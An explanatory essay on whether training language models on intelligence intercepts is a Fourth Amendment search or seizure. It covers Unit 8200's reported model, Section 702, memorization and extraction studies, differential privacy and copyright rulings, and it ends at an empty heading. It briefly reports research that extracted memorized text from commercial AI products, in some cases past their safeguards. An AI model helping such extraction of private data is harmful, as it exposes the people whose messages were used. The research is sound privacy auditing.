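# Whether training AI models on intercepted communications is a search or seizure

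## What is training on intercepts, and which legal terms does the question turn on?

In training on intercepts, an AI model learns from the text of communications that an intelligence agency acquired without the consent of the people communicating. The model here is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to a typed input (a prompt). Agencies have kept large archives of intercepts for decades. Legislators and officials wrote most of the rules for those archives with human readers and keyword searches in mind, and the rules mainly govern acquiring messages and later searching for them, reading them or passing them on.

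Training happens after interception and before an analyst prompts the finished model. The legal question is whether training is a separate act that needs its own justification, or whether the authority for the interception covers it. The same question arises when the analyst prompts the model.

### From interception to report

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), the main U.S. interception agency, wants the messages of a foreign official. In targeted collection, it starts from a selector, such as an email address or a phone number, and a U.S. communications company hands over the messages sent to and from it. The messages go into a database. At this stage they are raw, meaning that nobody has yet applied the rules that protect U.S. persons (citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain U.S. companies and associations). Software transcribes speech, translates it and attaches labels.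 This work falls under "processing" in the NSA's rules. The messages may then stay in the database for years.

An analyst searches the database by running a query, which is a name, address or other term that retrieves matching messages. The analyst then reads some of the results and writes a report. If an American appears in the report, the agency normally replaces the name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must request it and give a reason. Agencies are supposed to delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay critical of current practice, describes these procedures.

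Training comes after storage. Engineers copy much or all of the database to the computers that run the training, without needing a search term and possibly without anyone reading a message. An agency could then use the finished model to label new intercepts, to answer questions that once required an analyst to query the database, or to draft the report.

### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

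Take an invented message: "I'm waiting for you outside the school." The computer feeds in everything up to "the", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Say that "school" gets 5 percent. Since "school" is what the sender wrote, the training program computes an error from that one probability, normally as its negative natural logarithm:

error = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

A forecast of 100 percent would give an error of zero. The program then works out, for each weight separately, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces the error:

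new weight = old weight − (step size × rate of change of the error)

If the same words came up again, "school" might now get 6 percent, and the error would be about 2.8. In practice, the program averages the error over many passages before each step and repeats the cycle over an enormous amount of text.

It matters legally that training does not separate learning a language from learning the content of messages. The same operation adjusts the same weights whether it improves the prediction of a dialect word or of somebody's street address. The result is mostly general skill, but a model can also store passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization. After training, the model runs without access to the messages.

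In fine-tuning, engineers take a model already trained on a large, general body of text and repeat the training cycle on a smaller, specialized collection. The weights change, usually by less than in the first training, and the model learns the new material's vocabulary and style and some of its facts.

In retrieval, engineers connect a model to a searchable archive without changing the model's weights. When an analyst enters a prompt, a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model composes an answer from them. The messages stay in the archive, where the agency can count, restrict or delete them, and the system can record which ones it retrieved for each answer. A fine-tuned model answering from its weights does not search the archive. An agency can combine the two methods, and an analyst might not be able to tell which one produced a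 given answer, although the legal analysis could differ a good deal.

### What is publicly known

The best-documented case is Israeli. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed that Unit 8200, the interception arm of Israeli military intelligence, was building a large language model and training it on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. The article came from a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project existed. One source put the training text at 100 billion words of Arabic, which the army had obtained partly through surveillance in the occupied territories.

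Unit 8200 used intercepts mainly because it needed examples of spoken Arabic dialects. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official letters but not the dialects. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had refused the unit direct access to its model. Everyday private conversation in dialect hardly exists online in the quantity needed for training, but Unit 8200 had it in bulk. A security source told +972 Magazine that a call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for such a model.

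That remark matters for the law because rules on intercepts commonly require a message to have intelligence value before an agency may keep or share it. Messages that would fail this test are still useful for training because there are so many of them. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of a crime, in order to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

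Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. Sources expected it to answer questions about specific individuals. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, similarly said the appeal of such tools was that an officer could ask whether two people had ever met. The army did not address specific questions and said only that professionals oversee its use of technology through a rigorous process. There is little evidence of the model's use beyond these expectations, but the evidence for the project's existence and the origin of its data is fairly strong, because a named officer spoke about it in public and the anonymous sources agree with him.

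The investigation also described smaller models that Unit 8200 was already using to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. One scans for words thought to indicate "troublemaking". Sources said these models had increased the number of arrests. They are separate from the models trained on the archive of millions of conversations, so their effects are evidence about using AI to analyze intercepts, not about training AI on them.

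There is much less evidence about the United States. According to +972 Magazine, the Central Intelligence Agency has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for open-source information, which anyone can obtain, and British agencies are developing their own language models. Neither statement concerns training on intercepts. Just Security reports that the NSA was already using sophisticated tools to search and analyze its intercepts in 2013, that Congress has not addressed the use of AI in the main statutory program, and that if the court overseeing that program has considered the matter, its analysis is still classified. The government also has not disclosed whether it uses retrieval to keep a model's answers tied to sources. These accounts establish that U.S. agencies have archives of intercepts and an interest in the technology, but they do not establish whether any agency has trained a model on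 raw intercepts.

According to Just Security, the government does not count its foreign intelligence programs as "mass domestic surveillance" because they do not target U.S. persons. A public promise to keep AI out of mass domestic surveillance might therefore not cover an archive full of Americans' messages.

### A worked example

No U.S. case is public in any detail, so consider a hypothetical one. An agency holds 10 million intercepted messages. An American sent or received 200,000 of them, or one in fifty, and the rest passed between foreigners abroad. The agency fine-tunes an existing language model on all 10 million without first removing the 200,000. At thirty words per message, the training data comes to 300 million words, about 0.3 percent of the figure reported for Unit 8200. That is too little to train a capable model from scratch, but more than enough for fine-tuning.

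An analyst then gives the model three tasks. The first is to translate a slang phrase. The answer draws on usage across thousands of messages and reveals nothing about any one sender. The second is to describe a foreign network's members, its suppliers and how it moves money. That answer depends on what people wrote, and it may include an American who dealt with the network even though the analyst never typed an American's name. The third is to provide information about a named American. The answer could come from her own messages among the 200,000, from foreigners' remarks about her in the other 9.8 million, or from public text that the model was trained on before the agency began working with it. It could also be false, because language models make up facts and state them confidently.

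The same training run made all three answers possible, so a rule that applies only to training must treat the translator and the informant alike. If the rule instead applies only to prompts, it does not cover a model that the agency has trained but not yet used.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, is the constitutional limit on U.S. agencies. It reads in full: "The right of the people to be secure in their persons, houses, papers ..."

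The Fourth Amendment restricts the government only when it carries out a search or a seizure. Otherwise, the government is bound only by statutes and internal rules. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) summarizes the tests that courts apply, including two for a search. Under the first, the government conducts a search if it obtains information by "physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area", as when police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Under the second, it conducts a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually held and that society accepts as reasonable. This second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents recorded a man's calls from outside a public phone booth, and it means that listening in on a conversation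 can be a search even without a physical intrusion.

A seizure of property requires "some meaningful interference with an individual's possessory interests in that property". Police who take a laptop plainly meet that test. It is less clear that an agency meets it by copying a file, because the owner still has the original.

A search or seizure must be reasonable, which ordinarily means the government needs a warrant. A warrant is a judge's prior approval, based on probable cause, to search a particular place and seize particular things. Courts recognize exceptions to the warrant requirement, but they still ask whether the government's conduct was reasonable on the whole. In the worked example, if fine-tuning is a new search or seizure of the 200,000 messages, the agency needs a warrant or an exception that fits, and it is hard to imagine a warrant that particularly describes that many messages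 nobody has read. If fine-tuning is neither, the agency can rely on whatever made the interception lawful. Courts have given little guidance so far. The Congressional Research Service reviewed only a few cases on AI and surveillance in May 2026, and it drew its examples largely from automated license plate readers.

The amendment protects "the people", and in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) the Supreme Court considered who they are. U.S. drug agents, working with Mexican police, had searched two homes in Mexico without a U.S. warrant. The homes belonged to a Mexican citizen whom the United States was already holding for trial in California. The Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not apply. Chief Justice William Rehnquist read "the people" as those who belong to the national community or have otherwise formed a sufficient connection with the country, and he concluded that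 a few days in a U.S. jail did not create such a connection. Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but did not rely on the phrase "the people". He reasoned instead that a warrant requirement made little practical sense in Mexico. The holding is secure for a foreigner's property abroad, but the reasoning behind it is less settled.

Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports the prevailing view that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners outside the United States whom an agency targets for surveillance. On that view, 9.8 million of the messages in the example raise no constitutional issue for their writers, and only the other 200,000 are in dispute. The surveillance statutes draw a slightly different line. A foreign student living in Chicago on a visa is not a U.S. person under the statutory definition, but would have a good claim to be among "the people"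 the amendment protects.

### Incidental collection and Section 702

Those 200,000 messages are in the archive through incidental collection. The agency lawfully targeted only foreigners, but some of them wrote to Americans or heard from them. Collection of the Americans' messages is "incidental" in this sense because the Americans were not the targets, however many messages the agency collects and even if it expects and wants them. The one-in-fifty share in the example is made up because, as Just Security points out, the NSA has consistently refused to estimate the real figure.

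The main legal source of such messages is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed FISA in 1978, after revelations that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. For surveillance inside the United States, the act generally requires the government to convince a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), that there is probable cause to believe each target is a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration collected international communications outside that system. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes what followed. The program became public in 2005. In January 2007 the FISC approved a version of the whole program, but in May it insisted on approving each target.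 The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in response Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008.

Section 702 dropped the individual orders. It let agencies target non-U.S. persons whom they reasonably believed to be abroad, for foreign intelligence, and compel U.S. communications companies to help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, stresses this power to compel companies in *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification with three sets of procedures. Targeting procedures governed the choice of foreigners. Minimization procedures limited how agencies acquired, kept and shared information about U.S. persons. Querying procedures governed searches of messages that agencies already held. The FISC checked the certification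 and procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and either ordered corrections or approved the program for up to a year. It did not rule on the individual targets, who numbered close to 350,000 in 2025.

Section 702 has no separate set of procedures for training. Anyone who wants to regulate training under Section 702 has to fit it into the three existing sets, most plausibly by treating it as a kind of query or as a matter for minimization.

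The closest thing to a precedent comes from querying. Critics argue that when an official searches the stored messages for an American's name, this is a new Fourth Amendment search that needs its own warrant or an exception. According to Brookings, a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion and a trial judge's December 2024 ruling in the same case supported this argument, while the FISC has rejected it. If the critics are right, it is easier to argue that training is also a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, but this doesn't follow automatically because training doesn't single anyone out.

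Section 702 has been repealed but still has legal effect. Congress had set it to expire in April 2026 and extended it twice for short periods. It lapsed on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of its title of FISA, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and the FISC keeps its authority over them. The latest order is classified, but Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) quotes a letter, read out in the Senate by Senator Ron Wyden, that dates the order to March 17, 2026. Before the lapse, Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* disputed the claim that the program would "go dark" in June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge,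 2026) reported that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual FISC order for each target.

Renewal is likely in some form, but it was still in dispute in late November 2026 and had not passed by early December. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program, Michigan Public (2026) reported at the time of the lapse. Senator Mike Rounds described one plan to attach an extension to the annual defense bill before the new Congress sits (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden and others, who have long sought a warrant requirement, opposed any renewal without major reforms. The Congressional Research Service singled out bills that would either extend the old text unchanged or require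 a warrant for U.S.-person queries and narrow the range of companies that must assist. It mentions no proposal on training.

### Executive Order 12333

On June 6, 2026, with the lapse approaching, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A broadly similar order, Executive Order 12333, has governed U.S. intelligence activity as a whole since President Ronald Reagan issued it in 1981. It covers interception abroad that falls outside FISA, and no court approves or supervises collection under it.

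The order also permits bulk collection, which requires no selector or particular target. According to Just Security, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas under a program code-named SOMALGET and kept the audio for thirty days. According to the essay, the volume of material collected under the order almost certainly far exceeds that collected under Section 702. Nobody outside the government can verify this, but the difference in method makes it plausible.

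The kind of communications collected may matter as much for training as the volume. Section 702 yields the correspondence of foreigners whom an analyst picked out for a reason, while bulk collection yields a whole population's conversations, most of them about nothing in particular. Unit 8200 found it could not get that kind of material from the internet. An American agency that wanted to train a model of a spoken dialect would find its best text in bulk collection, which falls under the authority with the fewest outside checks.

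Agencies do apply minimization rules to what they collect under the order. These rules limit storage, access and the purposes of a search, and provide for masking names. According to Just Security, they are generally weaker than the rules under Section 702. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, for instance, has no specific rules for querying Americans' information in this material, only a general duty to act for a valid purpose and within the law. If the 10 million messages in the example came from bulk collection abroad, the Fourth Amendment would still protect the Americans among the senders. But the executive branch alone would have written the detailed rules for using their messages, and no judge would have reviewed those rules before the training began.

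## Does a trained model still contain the messages?

The fine-tuned model in the worked example runs without access to the 10 million messages, but some of their text may survive in its weights. The answers to several legal questions depend on whether it does. Deleting an American's email after five years achieves little if a model can still reproduce it, but there is hardly anything left to delete if the email only slightly improved the model's grasp of slang. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman 2026) asserts that fine-tuning leaves no stored copy of the documents in the model, but concedes that models sometimes reproduce passages. It is hard to defend the claim that no copy is stored for the passages a model can reproduce.

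### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized training text if the text is stored in its weights, and someone extracts that text by getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) insists on the distinction because a model may have memorized text that nobody can extract. Researchers still measure memorization mostly through extraction. They typically prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, long enough that coincidence is an implausible explanation for an exact match.

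Short matches are much weaker evidence. Cooper wrote the note to criticize a paper that counted runs of five words as memorized, although any competent model might produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table". This is a problem for intercepts because the most sensitive item in a message is often a name or a phone number. For items that short, researchers need a control. They can give the same prompt to a model that never saw the message, or prompt the trained model with the beginning of a different message, and check whether the name or number still appears.

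Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, go further and argue that output alone is never proof, since a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost anything. They measure memorization in bits of information. They estimate how many bits it takes to encode a text using a general reference model, and subtract the number needed when the trained model is available too. A random ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ equally likely values. If the trained model gives the right number a probability of 50 percent, then:

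memorized information = −log₂(10⁻¹⁰) − (−log₂(0.5)) ≈ 33.2 − 1 = 32.2 bits

This measure does not count knowledge of grammar or slang that the reference model shares, so it suits legal questions about particular messages.

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training set. It commonly relies on models predicting text they were trained on with lower error than similar text they were not trained on. The person running the test must already have the text, so the test reveals no new content. It could still reveal a secret. A foreign official who learned that an agency had trained a model on one of his emails would know that the agency had intercepted it.

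### How much models memorize

Most later studies build on *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, in which Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted the GPT-Neo family of models with passages from its training data, an 825-gigabyte public collection called The Pile. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract, and each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share extracted. Longer prompts also raised that share. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450.

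Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled this sample with repeated text, so those percentages are a poor guide to how much of an average passage a model memorizes. They estimated that at least 1 percent of The Pile as a whole was memorized. As a control, they tested a model of similar size that had trained on different text. It completed about 6 percent of the sample, compared with 40 percent for its GPT-Neo counterpart, and most of its correct completions were number sequences and stock phrases.

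A model's size limits how much it can store. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and found that storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorized it until they were full, then increasingly learned general patterns instead. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it can contain at most a small part of that text, even in compressed form.

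Whether a model has the capacity to memorize a whole archive depends on the archive's size. The 100 billion words reported for Unit 8200 would fill at least several hundred gigabytes, far more than an 8-billion-weight model can store. The 300 million words in the worked example would fill only about 1.8 gigabytes. Capacity alone would not prevent a model of that size from memorizing them all, although an existing model has already used much of its capacity on earlier training.

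An average can hide complete memorization of particular texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. The probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly. A model that gave every correct token 90 percent would complete the passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent).

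Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, released by Meta, had memorized about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from the wider book collection, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It generated nearly the entire first *Harry Potter* novel from the book's opening words. The researchers could extract less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, at the thresholds they compared. In books published after the model's training, their method found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so false positives are unlikely to explain the results.

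Commercial products have safeguards against reproducing training text, but these do not remove the text from the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four products from 2025. The best run on each product recovered 95.8 percent of one *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. For two of the four, the researchers did not need to circumvent safeguards. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

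### Emails, phone numbers and hospital records

Tests on famous novels are a poor guide to whether a model retains intercepted messages, because copies and quotations of the novels appear all over the internet, while a private message may appear only once. Tests on personal data are closer to the legal problem, but their results conflict on how much a single occurrence matters.

Maricato's *Leak It* (2026) covers 500 documents from The Pile that each contained a real email address or phone number. Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on The Pile, produced the exact address or number for 83 of them (16.6 percent) when sampled repeatedly. Prompts from other documents did not produce the same identifiers, so the model was not producing them at random.

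Fine-tuning can expose more. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes experiments with emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number, then prompted each model with the text that came before the number. When an email appeared once in the training data, Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct number 33.5 percent of the time and Qwen-2.5-1.5B 44.8 percent. When it appeared five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 percent. The rates may be lower for secret messages, because the Enron emails have been public for years and the models could already have been trained on them.

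In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) got much lower rates from the same Llama model. They inserted email addresses and phone numbers into the training data between one and fifty times. Llama reproduced few of those inserted once or twice, but 16.4 percent of those inserted five times, 64.4 percent at ten and 94.7 percent at twenty. Gemma-3-1B's rate stayed near zero through ten repetitions and reached 61.7 percent only at fifty. The two studies differ in their data and training set size, among other things, and either difference could explain part of the gap. An agency could not determine the risk for its own model from either study.

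Hospital records resemble intercepts in another way, since the names in them are irrelevant to the task the model is learning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. When they prompted Llama 3.2 1B with the text preceding a patient's or doctor's name, it almost never supplied the right one. It did produce 1,334 different names that occurred somewhere in the records, but the original model, which had never seen the records, produced 719 such names, presumably because many German names are common. Much of what looks like leakage in such a test is therefore coincidence. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) deals with the same problem in Enron addresses by checking each output against the training data, because a model can invent a well-formed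 address.

Szep and colleagues also found that repetition was a poor predictor of extraction. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often it was extracted, and the model tended not to memorize names in document headers, although these were among the most frequent. They suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. If so, an agency might not be able to make training safe just by removing duplicates.

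*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), however, found that models fine-tuned with LoRA were highly resistant to extraction. LoRA is a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set. But the Enron experiment and Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, so the method may reduce leakage but doesn't prevent it.

Membership inference works better on fine-tuned models than on models trained from scratch on huge collections. Researchers usually report its accuracy as the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text, so 50 percent is guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models with up to a billion weights, and accuracy stayed below 70 percent in practical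 settings. Noor and colleagues exceeded 96 percent on several fine-tuned models, but the same test was only 54 percent accurate when they used it to predict which items the model would reproduce. A test can therefore detect that a message influenced a model even if nobody can extract the message.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra message. Training involves random choices, so each set could lead to many possible models. The training method is differentially private if, for every group S of possible models:

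Pr(model in S, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, trained on D′) + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which Noor and colleagues set at one in 100,000.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the agency trained on a certain email. The odds are 1 to 99. Leaving delta aside, nothing the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. With ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4:

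highest possible odds = 7.4 × (1/99) ≈ 0.075, which is a probability of about 7 percent

With ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the observer's belief could rise from 1 percent to 60 percent. These are upper limits, and actual attacks may fall well short of them.

The usual method of differentially private training caps how far each example can move the model's weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. When Noor and colleagues tested capping alone, it delayed extraction on some models, but on Gemma-3 it raised the extraction rate for items repeated fifty times from 61.7 to 83.3 percent. When they also added noise, with ε = 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for items repeated fifty times.

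That result is better than the guarantee ensures, because the guarantee covers one example at a time. If three of a woman's messages are in the archive, the limit for all three is e^(3ε). With ε = 2, an observer's confidence could rise from 1 percent to 80 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore warned that differential privacy does not stop a model from memorizing heavily duplicated text. An agency could protect each person instead of each message by treating everything one person wrote as a single example. It would then need to know who wrote what, and would have to cap and blur the training much more. The protection would still not cover what other people wrote about her. In the worked example, an American could have strong protection for her own emails while the model learned her address from her foreign correspondents' emails.

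The protection also makes the model less accurate. In one test, Noor and colleagues had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. With ε = 5, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent and Gemma-2's from 87 to 74 percent. VaultGemma, which Google had built with differential privacy from the start, fell from 54 to 32 percent, no better than guessing. These were small models, and larger ones may lose less. On the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the output of names from the records by more than 60 percent, but training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs.

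### Removing a message after training

An agency might instead train normally and try to remove a message later. It cannot delete the message from a model as it would delete a row from a database. Every training step after the message started from weights that the message had already changed, so subtracting the original change would leave the message's small effects on later adjustments. The sure method is to retrain from the last version saved before the message was used, which is expensive if requests arrive every week.

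Machine unlearning methods approximate retraining a model without the data, using less computation. Szep and colleagues tested UnDial, which trains the model further to lower the probability it gives to the words to be unlearned. It was quicker and more stable than differential privacy, and it did considerably better when the researchers sampled many answers to each prompt. The results depended heavily on which names the researchers used for the unlearning.

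This success does not show that unlearning deletes a particular person's data, because the researchers used one set of names for unlearning and then tried to extract a different set. The model became more likely to withhold names in general, which is useful but is not deletion. Suppressed text may also come back, so a model that has stopped reproducing a message may still contain it. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on new data, and the altered model then produced passages of *New York Times* articles that it had memorized long before.

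### Answers from data protection and copyright law

European regulators and courts have already had to decide whether a model contains its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a developer cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through prompts, even unintentionally. National authorities assess this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

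By that standard, a model that returns two-thirds of the phone numbers that appeared ten times in its training data would fail, but one that withstood thorough extraction tests could pass. EU data protection law does not govern national security work, so the opinion applies to an intelligence agency only by analogy.

Two copyright judgments issued within a week of each other in November 2025 reached opposite results. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights organization sued over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* recounts that very simple prompts, such as a request for the text of a named song, had produced the lyrics. The court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. It held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", in the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and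 did not require GEMA to show where in the weights they were.

According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the Munich court also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to prepare the training data, but not memorization in the model. *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI had decided to appeal.

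In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, even though the developer had copied Getty's pictures to train it. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

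Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, Tobitt (2025) reported. It was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win on that argument would not show that the weights contain pictures, because the ruling would interpret the phrase "infringing copy" in British copyright law.

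The judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics with little prompting, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model before it stored none of the pictures. Both findings could be right, since memorization varies so much from one text to another. In the United States, Taylor Wessing notes that the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyze whether weights are copies. The court found little proof that the model reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues found hardly any memorization of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

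### When the model is a copy

Suppose an American supplier in the worked example ends every email with the same name, company and phone number, and the archive holds fifty of these emails. If the fine-tuned model produces the number when prompted with the text before it, and the original model does not, it is fair to say that the fine-tuned model contains a copy of that signature. The same is true of a form letter or widely forwarded message that the model can recite, and of a message that occurred only once, if the match is long enough, or the control good enough, to rule out coincidence.

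Those passages don't justify calling the whole model a copy of the archive. The call about waiting outside a school adjusts the weights in much the same direction as thousands of similar calls, and very probably no one could recover it. A model that has learned only how people in a region talk is not a copy of their conversations. But failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it if the person trying didn't have the text that came before it. With secret intercepts, usually only the agency has that text, and only the agency can compare the model's outputs with the originals.

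The description fits worst when the model reports what people wrote without repeating their words. If someone asked about the foreign network, the model might combine details from many emails and answer correctly that the American supplied the network with parts. A test that looks for matching passages would find nothing. The model would not contain a copy of any email in the Munich court's sense, but it would contain information about a U.S. person that came from intercepts, and minimization rules concern information as well as documents.

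## Is copying messages into a training run a seizure?

To train a model on the 10 million messages, engineers must first copy them to the computers that run the training. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with a person's possessory interest in it. The government can seize property without examining it, so whether the copying is a seizure doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the messages. The *Jacobsen* test is hard to apply to copying because the owner keeps the original, and it leaves open whether her possessory interest covers only her own copy or also control over who else has one.

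### Copying as a way of taking control

In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer who was lawfully inside an apartment suspected that an expensive stereo was stolen. He lifted the turntable, read the serial number and wrote it down. The Supreme Court held that lifting the turntable was a search, but that writing down the number was not a seizure because it did not "meaningfully interfere" with the man's possession of the number or the equipment.

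Lower courts extended this reasoning to photographs and then to computer files. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), FBI agents downloaded a suspect's files from a remote server and held them until they had a warrant. The judge found no seizure because the files stayed intact and the suspect could still use them. *Redefining Possessory Interests* (Taticchi, 2010) reports that many courts have held that copying information is not a seizure because the owner keeps it.

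Other decisions suggest that copying is a seizure. In *United States v. Jefferson* (2008), a federal judge in Virginia ruled that agents who photographed a congressman's papers had seized the information in them, because he no longer had sole possession of it. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court repeatedly called wiretapping a "search and seizure", which suggests that recording a call seizes it. *Berger* is closer to the interception of messages than *Hicks* is. The argument that copying is not a seizure because the owner keeps the original is also weaker for phone calls, since a caller normally has no original to keep.

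The law professor Orin Kerr once thought *Hicks* meant that copying a file could not be a seizure. He changed his mind, and in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (Kerr, 2010) he proposed a test that would reconcile most of the cases. He argued that the power to seize is the power to freeze evidence, or bring it under the government's control for later use. The officer in *Hicks* wrote down something he had already seen, so his note only helped him remember it. A computer can copy thousands of files that no official has seen, which adds to what the government controls.

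Kerr compared two investigations. In one, agents take a suspect's computer and quickly give him a copy of his data. In the other, they copy the data and leave the computer with him. Everyone agrees that the first is a seizure, yet in both cases the suspect ends up with his data and the government ends up with a copy.

Under Kerr's test, copying data is not a seizure if an official has already observed the data, or if the copying is part of the data's ordinary course, as when a mail server copies an email to deliver it. Neither exception covers a wiretap on an email account. Kerr likened such a wiretap to a compulsory "bcc" to the government and concluded that it seizes every message at the moment of copying.

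### Keeping a lawful copy for too long

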